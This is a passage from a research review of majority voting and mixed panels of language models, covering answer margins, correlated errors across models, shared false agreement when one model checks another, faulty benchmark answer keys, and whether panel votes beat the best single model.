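Bahuguna then took new samples from Qwen and measured the margin of the answer token alone, which is the difference between the log-probability of the letter the model wrote and that of the next most likely option. If the margin could help choose between answers, samples that disagreed with the winning answer should have had smaller margins, at least on questions where the vote was right. But their median margin was at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the letter the model wrote. Bahuguna confirmed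 this result on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

The likely reason is that the model has already reached an answer in its reasoning by the time it writes the letter. After writing "so the answer is B", it is almost certain to choose B, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

When Bahuguna compared samples across all questions, the margin carried some information: it was above 10 for 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones. But within a single question, correct samples were no more likely than wrong ones to have a high margin. A vote chooses between answers to the same question, so the information across questions doesn't help it. Bahuguna did not build a rule from the margin, and a more complicated rule might still benefit from it.

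### What happens with reasoning models

Bahuguna also wanted to test reasoning models, but couldn't on a small budget with services that charge by the token. One model was unavailable. MiniMax-M2.7 gave an answer only 65% of the time even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B finished no answers within 4,096 tokens. Scoring only the completed answers would have skewed the results toward questions that need less reasoning.

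Althoubi partly fills this gap by comparing Qwen3 with long reasoning on and off. On GPQA Diamond, long reasoning reduced the number of questions that most samples got wrong, but many remained.

| Qwen3 on GPQA Diamond | Accuracy, one sample | Questions with fewer than half of eight samples right | Two wrong samples agree | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning off | 50.8% | 47.0% | 65% | 1,922 |
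| 8B, reasoning on | 62.9% | 33.9% | 77% | 9,458 |
| 32B, reasoning off | 57.4% | 38.8% | 61% | 1,363 |
| 32B, reasoning on | 69.5% | 27.3% | 74% | 7,219 |

The third column isn't quite the share of harmed questions, because a right answer with three votes out of eight can still win. Such wins were rare. Across the study's five tests and eight models, when between one and three of eight samples were right, the vote was right about 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

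For a model that can use either longer reasoning or voting, longer reasoning was the better use of computation. Longer reasoning took about five times as many tokens and raised accuracy by 12 points. Eight votes take eight times as many tokens, and on GPQA they raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the four models without long reasoning and 5.3 points for the four with it.

Average accuracy can keep rising well beyond eight votes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from several open-weight models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, accuracy rose as the number of votes increased from 10 to 100 on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and two years of the AIME contest. More votes can still lower accuracy on many individual questions while the average rises.

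### Overriding the majority

When a vote picks a wrong answer, the right one is sometimes among the other samples. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) took 24 samples per question from Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The vote was right on 94.5% of questions, and one of the two leading answers was right on 97.3%. Most of their attempts to close this gap, such as asking the model to review its answers, lowered accuracy because they replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

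They had more success with a cautious rule that treats the original vote as evidence and adds to it. The model solves the question again in two ways, first by restating what it asks, and then by starting from an interpretation that fits one of the two leading answers. Let b₁ and b₂ be the original votes for the leader and the runner-up, f₁ and f₂ their votes in the first kind of rerun, and g₁ and g₂ their votes in the second. The rule switches to the runner-up if

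ln((b₂+1)/(b₁+1)) + r_f · ln((f₂+1)/(f₁+1)) + r_g · ln((g₂+1)/(g₁+1)) > 0.

The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of reruns that ended in one of the two leading answers. In one case where the majority was wrong, the original vote was 18 to 4 for the leader, and the two kinds of rerun favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With both weights at 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61. The last term, which comes from only four answers, is enough to outweigh the first, so the sum is positive and the rule switches to the runner-up.

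The rule never lowered overall accuracy across three model families and three mathematics tests. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions by about four points.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted the errors each method corrected separately from those it introduced, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many right answers a method makes wrong. They gave 150 questions from recent mathematics contests to three open-weight reasoning models and took a vote over 16 samples. They then obtained eight more answers and replaced the winning answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one.

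The eight answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs that the model wrote, or from a second model. The table gives the results per 100 votes when five of the eight answers had to agree. The split between corrected and introduced errors is approximate for more reasoning and for the less accurate second model.

| Source of the eight answers | Votes changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change |
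|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | under 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Executed programs | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.1 |
| A more accurate second model | 11.3 | 9.0 | 0.4 | +8.6 |
| A less accurate second model | 4.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

More reasoning changed little because the new samples came from the same model. When the original vote was wrong, the new samples usually split among several answers, and 31% of the time at least five of the eight repeated the wrong winner. Programs repeated it only 11% of the time. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang asked the model to predict what its programs would print instead of running them. The predictions changed no votes. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the changes affected only five different questions.

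Requiring six of the eight programs to agree gave the best result for that method, correcting 2.6 errors per 100 votes and introducing none. A stricter rule did not always make a change more likely to correct an error. With a more accurate second model, 84% of changes corrected an error when seven of the eight answers had to agree, but 54% did when all eight had to agree. The unanimous changes occurred on only five questions, so this drop could be due to chance.

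When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 original samples only 43% of the time. Choosing a different sample could not have corrected the other 57% of errors, which required a new answer.

When a more accurate second model brings a large gain, using that model alone is a simpler alternative. The weakest of the three, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.6% with 16 votes. Qwen3-30B's answers raised this to 83.6%, but eight votes from Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.0%.

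## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

A mixed panel relies on its members making different mistakes. Several surveys have compared models' answers question by question and found a large overlap in the mistakes.

### How often wrong answers match

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them missed. On many of these, the models must have favoured wrong answers or the answer key must have been wrong, because blind guessing can't explain so many. When 37 models guess on a question with ten options, they all miss it only 2% of the time, so they would have to guess on about 7,900 questions to all miss 160. Every pair would then share at least about 6,400 errors, but the median pair shared about 4,600.

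A later, much larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers to MMLU-Pro from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face and answers to MMLU from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Unlike the correlation r, this measure depends on which wrong answer each model gave.

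They also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and measured how strongly the models' rating errors correlated. The lower part of the table gives the change in matching errors associated with each factor, with the other factors held constant.

| | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
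| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | – |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% | – |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (uncertain) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

When both models in a pair were wrong, every pair on MMLU-Pro and 97.5% of pairs on MMLU gave the same wrong answer more often than if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was highest between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the MMLU questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

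On MMLU, two models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they were highly accurate or shared a developer, but the increase associated with high accuracy was six times as large. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than one would expect from the number of companies.

The résumé result is harder to interpret. The correlation between rating errors was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different developers, but each error is a model's rating minus a human's. Subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings makes their errors correlate even if the ratings are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the same problem in its reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. If two forecasters assigned probabilities with a standard deviation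 of 0.2, unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

Comparisons between models also have to allow for accuracy, since two very accurate models must agree on most questions. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) reports that one common measure of diversity rose and fell almost exactly with the models' average error rate, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on three tests.

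Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that makes this allowance. It compares how often two models agree, c, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c₀:

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, then c₀ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1). Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.54. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives every option instead of only its chosen answer.

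Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their similarity measure, CAPA, also counts matching right answers, so it can rise just because some questions are harder than others. But they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend.

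### Two models that accept the same false claim

Matching errors do the most damage when one model checks another, because an error that both make passes the check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the rate of false agreement is

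FA = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors give a false agreement rate of 0.5%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%. At that rate, the weaker model also accepts about half of the false claims that the better model accepts. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims.

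The study tested 15 open-weight models, from five families and with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. It recorded each model's verdict on a claim as the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked if the claim was true. It also recorded a verdict from a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false claims using the numbers the model computes internally.

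With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without two of the five families because each had only one model, and those models were less accurate than average. With the first type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation term from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the product of the error rates rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Even removing all correlation would have left about half of the false agreement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than knowing which families its models come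 from.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also suggests that model family is a weak guide to which models make the same mistakes. It tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. Errors weren't measurably more alike within a family than across families.

The models' own yes-or-no answers produced more false agreement than the probes. Two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because many models tend to answer "Yes". When Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold so that the answers accepted as many claims as the first type of probe, false agreement was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

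### A check that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask each model about both separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

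The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. It is called a floor because false agreement, the share of pairs in which both accept the false claim, can't be lower. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The check confirms these 6 errors, so the floor is 6%.

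In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both did, no analysis of their verdicts alone can distinguish them from two models that were both right, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged. The check therefore works worst for models that never contradict themselves, however often they are wrong.

For the models' yes-or-no answers, the floor captured 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes", because a model that accepts everything contradicts itself on every pair. After adjustment for this tendency, the floor captured 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%. The check also requires at least one claim in each pair to be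 false. If both are true, two models that correctly accept them will appear to share an error.

### What could explain the overlap

Matching errors can come from flaws in the test. Bradley found seven questions on which 36 or 37 of the 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. On six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3% of the questions in a four-option test, and that models otherwise err independently and choose wrong options at random. Two models that would score 60% with a perfect key choose the same option on 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. For two models that would score 90%, the figure is 73%. Faulty keys alone could therefore make more accurate models appear to share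 more mistakes, the trend that both Kim and Goel report.

In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the errors of the five most accurate models, in a sample of 598 difficult images, were on images that two AI judges considered mislabelled.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for faulty answer keys in seven benchmarks. Stronger models are normally more likely to give the keyed answer. Their method flagged the 874 questions (about 5% of those analysed) where the opposite pattern fit better. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. But GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments, so a misconception common to strong models could be mistaken for a faulty key. Land and Bikel note that the models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish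 a faulty key from a wrong option that strong models tend to choose.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the question is worth checking, but the key may still be right because models can make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that answer questions about images. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the questions were shuffled. For 8.9% of questions, all usable answers agreed on an option other than the keyed one, and the study describes these questions only as candidates for label errors. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), seven runs agreed against the key on two GPQA Diamond questions, and a manual check found independent evidence that the key was wrong for one of them.

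Gorbett and colleagues also tested models on Geometry of Truth, a dataset of simple factual statements with almost no wrong labels. The errors in the models' yes-or-no answers still had a correlation of 0.28, so faulty answer keys don't explain all of the shared mistakes.

Another possible cause is that some wrong options attract most models. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of these, it still strongly preferred that answer when Bradley also removed the question, leaving only the options.

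In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from six families on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, trying to allow for both question difficulty and attractive options.

1. For each pair of models, they used the failure rate of the other 16 as a measure of each question's difficulty.
2. They estimated how often each model in the pair fails at that difficulty, and multiplied the two rates to get the expected rate of joint failure.
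3. They used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option was, and from this how often the pair's wrong answers should match.

Even after the adjustment for difficulty, some pairs of models failed together, and in the same way, more often than expected. They included pairs within the Llama family and pairs of recent models from different developers, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adjustment can overstate or understate the dependence between models. Sixteen models give only a rough measure of difficulty, so any differences left uncorrected can look like dependence. But the method also treats mistakes that nearly every model makes as a result of difficulty, so it misses the most widely shared errors.

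The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali required models to answer correctly under every ordering of the options, only a marginal pattern remained.

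Researchers most often attribute shared mistakes to shared training, which is also the hardest explanation to test. Most large models learn from overlapping parts of the public internet, and many also learn from text that other models wrote. Developers then use similar methods to train them to follow instructions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists training data, human feedback and architecture as possible causes but tests none of them. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions, and found that models with an alternative architecture, Mamba, may not add enough variety. Neither comparison isolates a cause, because the models also differ in other ways.

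Surveys of existing models can show that models make the same errors and which kinds of models do so most. They can't separate the effect of training data from that of training methods, since two models from one developer usually share both, and companies often keep the details secret. A direct test would be to train models that differ in only one respect and compare their errors. Goel and colleagues also point out that nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

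### What agreement is worth as evidence

A user without an answer key needs to know how much to trust an answer that two models share, but not why their errors match. In the earlier example, two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions and both wrong on 15, so both are right on 75. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint failures, as the average pair does on MMLU, they agree on 84 answers, 9 of which are wrong. Across the 71 models on MMLU, two models gave the same wrong answer to a similar share of questions, 9.2% on average.

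When the two models in this example agree, their answer is wrong 11% of the time, about half the error rate of either model alone. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the shared answer would be wrong only 2% of the time. Agreement is still useful evidence, but someone who assumes independence would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of five.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions, using each model's majority answer over repeated samples.

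| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess for Opus could be a coincidence, but the other two excesses probably are not. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, so for every pair, at least a fifth of the answers they agreed on were wrong. There were six questions that all four models missed, and Ding warns that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

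Disagreement can still help find errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is according to a second model that reads it. This measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on MMLU, GSM8K and the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. On MMLU, the second model didn't need to be stronger than the first.

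With larger panels, a user may read too much into disagreement. In the earlier example from Sasahara and colleagues, 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time split visibly on 61% of questions, with at least two votes on each side, although the majority is almost certainly right. For K advisers with accuracy p and error rate q = 1 − p, the probability of such a split is

1 − q^(K−1) · (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) · (Kq + p).

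Swapping p and q leaves this formula unchanged, so a panel whose members are right 10% of the time splits as often as one whose members are right 90% of the time. The user therefore can't tell from how often a panel splits whether most of its members are usually right or usually wrong.

A unanimous vote also looks the same whether the advisers are all right or all wrong, so even rare shared errors make it less trustworthy. If these 20 advisers all give the same wrong answer on 1% of questions and are independent on the rest, about one in 13 unanimous votes is wrong.

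Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking for a "dissent deficit", where a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, after allowing for question difficulty and unequal accuracy. A large deficit is evidence of shared errors, but rare shared errors are much harder to detect this way. In the example with shared failures on 1% of questions, the panel's split rate falls only from 60.8% to 60.2%.

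The same problem affects models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues used judges' own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Goel and colleagues had judges mark written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

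Kuai and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of other judges or of the model they were grading. A plain majority vote of three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adjusting for overlap as well raised it to 88.2%, so almost all of the gain came from weighting by accuracy.

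## Experiments with mixed panels: does the vote beat the best single model?

In most experiments, a mixed panel's vote scores higher than the panel's average member but no higher than its best one. Overlapping mistakes make another model's vote less valuable, but a panel can still beat all of its members. The exceptions where it does mostly involve models of similar accuracy.

### Nine judges, about two votes

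*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

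The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and 67.5% for the judges on average. The vote's lead over the best judge was two items, fewer than the 11 ties that were broken by a fixed arbitrary rule. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

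Kohli also estimated how well the same judges would have done if they had erred independently.

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed.
2. Within each group, count how often each judge gives each label when the right label is "implies", and do the same for the other two labels.
3. For every item, draw nine labels from these frequencies, each independently of the others, and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

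The simulated vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real vote. The grouping is meant to allow for difficulty, but it treats all items in a group with the same right label as equally hard. The simulation would overestimate the vote's accuracy on any items that are hard for models but easy for people. With ten groups instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap instead of 6.8%. The rest of the gap is an upper estimate of the effect of shared mistakes, because some of it may come from difficulty that human disagreement doesn't measure.

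Some of the shared mistakes are debatable too. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Of these, 36 were in the group with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the people had given the panel's answer. But contested labels can't fully explain the correlation, since it was 0.44 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the key doesn't depend on a poll.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge dissented, the vote was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was a useful signal, but 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

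Kohli repeated the experiment on RewardBench and on two more sets of inference questions, SNLI and AlphaNLI.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Vote | Best judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature changed almost nothing on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%.

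### Why weighting the judges barely helps

A plain vote doesn't use what is known about each judge, so Kohli tried three ways of weighting the judges' votes. The simplest gives each judge a weight equal to its accuracy. This raised the score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% but did not change it on the other three datasets.

The weights can only break ties because the judges' accuracies are so close, ranging from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI. The four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst 3.30, so the four best can't outvote the five worst. The same holds for every one-vote lead with lower vote counts, such as 4 to 3. Ties are impossible on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine judges choose between two options.

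Another method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, without an answer key. It assumes that judges err independently of one another given the right answer. When most judges make the same mistake, the mistake therefore looks like a correct answer and those judges look reliable. The method scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than the plain vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it gained 0.8 points and closed 10.5% of the gap to the independence prediction. Kohli bases the conclusion that established methods close at most 11% of the gap on this result.

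That limit leaves out the third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with other judges' errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points below the plain vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers it too unstable to rely on.

The MNLI vote was wrong on 280 items, but at least one judge was right on 229 of them, so in principle there was plenty of room for improvement. A fixed set of weights can recover those answers only if the same judges tend to be right when the majority is wrong. If the correct dissenter varies from item to item, giving any one judge more weight corrects some answers but makes others wrong.

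### Panels of three and of fifteen

Nine particular judges could be an unlucky choice. Kim avoided this problem by testing every possible panel of three from a pool of models.

| Test | Models in pool | Panels of three | Panels that beat their best member | Average change from best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 4,060 | 404 (10.0%) | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 22 | 1,540 | 72 (4.7%) | −2.7 points |
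| MuSiQue | 20 | 1,140 | 7 (0.6%) | −7.1 points |

MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several documents. On all three tests, every panel had a member that correctly answered a question the best member missed, but the vote seldom scored higher than the best member.

A short calculation gives the condition for a gain. A majority of three is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Let D be the share of questions that two members both miss, averaged over the three pairs, and let F be the share that all three miss. Adding up the three pairs counts a question with two wrong members once and a question with three wrong members three times, so the vote's error rate is 3D − 2F. If the best member has accuracy B, the change from voting is

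G = (1 − B) − (3D − 2F).

Suppose the best member of a three-model panel is wrong on 15% of questions and all three are wrong on 5%. If each pair is wrong together on 8%, including the 5% where all three are wrong, the vote is wrong on 14%, one point better than the best member. Raising the rate for each pair to 10% makes the vote wrong on 20%, five points worse than the best member.

Two features of the experiment make voting look worse than it needs to. Kim counts an answer as right only if at least two members are right, so a three-way split always counts as an error, though a user could follow the best model in those cases. The pools also mixed strong and weak models, with accuracies from 40% to 92% on MMLU-Pro, and few people would deliberately build most of the resulting panels.

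Chen ran a similar experiment on all 455 three-model panels that can be formed from 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as much cheaper ones. Most panels did worse than their best member. The average loss was about 2 points on a mixture of easier tests and 10 points on the harder MMLU-Pro, where two weaker models could more often outvote a strong one.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 74.6% for the average member. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, answering 19 more questions correctly than the vote did. Three other models also beat the vote.

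When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may exaggerate the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always agrees with itself. Unequal skill also contributed to the result, because the two weakest models were right on about 58% of the questions but their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

### Questions that every model misses

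At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but 15 blind guesses per question would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to recover them. Some of the right answers were surely more than guesses, but the figure can't show how many.

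A question's format strongly affects the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen measured this rate on several kinds of question, using up to 67 models from 21 providers.

| Questions | Models | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Hardest level of MATH | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
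| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | below 3% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The rate on MATH-500 is about 2.5 times what the Gaussian model predicts from pairwise correlations, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. On the programming problems the ratio is 3.1, but this estimate is based on five problems and could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6.2.

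The mathematics counts may also include questions that the models answered correctly. Chen's best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, whereas the reasoning models in Althoubi's experiments all scored at least 94.8% with a single sample. Chen left out models built purely for reasoning, which could account for some of the difference. But Chen warns that the program that extracts answers can penalise wordy models, and if it can't match the form of a correct answer, every model would be marked wrong on that question. Such errors are less likely to affect the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

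The two GPQA rows come from the same set of questions. Chen removed the answer options, had 18 models write their own answers, and had each answer graded by five models other than the one that wrote it. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with a complete set of answers. That count rises to 19 if all five graders must accept an answer and falls to 3 if one is enough. The questions with incomplete answers were harder, so leaving them out probably lowered the share of questions that every model failed.

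Guessing can explain much of the contrast. If no model knows the answer to a four-option question, 52 independent guesses will all be wrong only about once in three million times. Without options, lucky guesses are rare, so questions that no model can answer show up as co-failures. A co-failure rate of zero on a multiple-choice test therefore still gives a co-failure ceiling of 100%, but much of the apparent room for improvement below that ceiling may come from lucky guesses, which no vote could exploit.

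Choosing one model to answer each question, instead of voting, didn't close the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model either. On Chen's mixture of easier tests, the best single model scored 92.3%, and at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7% of questions. A router trained to predict which model would be right beat the best single model by half a percentage point on new questions, which was within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

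### Members of similar accuracy

A weaker model can help a stronger one by being right where the stronger one is wrong, but it can also do harm by being wrong where the stronger one is right. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, gives a rule for pairs based on this. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right and Δ the difference in accuracy between the two. The share that only the stronger model gets right is then r + Δ, so unless the two are equally accurate, adding the weaker model puts more correct answers at risk than it could add.

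Voting can still help if it converts more of the possible gains than of the possible losses. Ali took 24 samples per question from each of ten open-weight models and pooled them in pairs, with the weaker model holding 40% of the vote. On 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the pooled vote corrected 33.8% of the answers it could gain and spoiled 16.5% of those it could lose. The expected change is therefore about

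0.338r − 0.165(r + Δ) = 0.173r − 0.165Δ,

which is positive when r is larger than about 0.95Δ. In other words, the weaker model has to be right alone on roughly as many questions as the difference in accuracy between the two.

The two best models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, scored 69.0% and 67.9% when each voted over its own samples. Only Qwen was right on about 7% of the questions, so the rule predicts a gain of about 1.1 points from pairing them. The actual gain was 1.5 points. MedGemma-27B scored 46.7%, so pairing it with Gemma gives an accuracy gap of Δ = 22.3 points. With r ≈ 4.6%, the rule predicts a loss of about 2.9 points.

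The baseline is the stronger model's own vote over 24 samples, which makes this a demanding test for a mixed vote. With the 40% share, 20 of the 45 pairs beat the baseline on SuperGPQA, by at most 2.7 points, and 11 did on GPQA Diamond. Only 7 did on a set of computer forensics tasks, where the average pair scored 3.5 points below the baseline.

On the forensics tasks, Gemma scored 22.4% and Qwen 31.1%. Giving Gemma 40% of the vote lowered the score by half a point. When Gemma's weight was between a twelfth and a sixth of Qwen's, Gemma could do little except break Qwen's ties, and the score rose by 1.5 points, a gain that came from only two questions.

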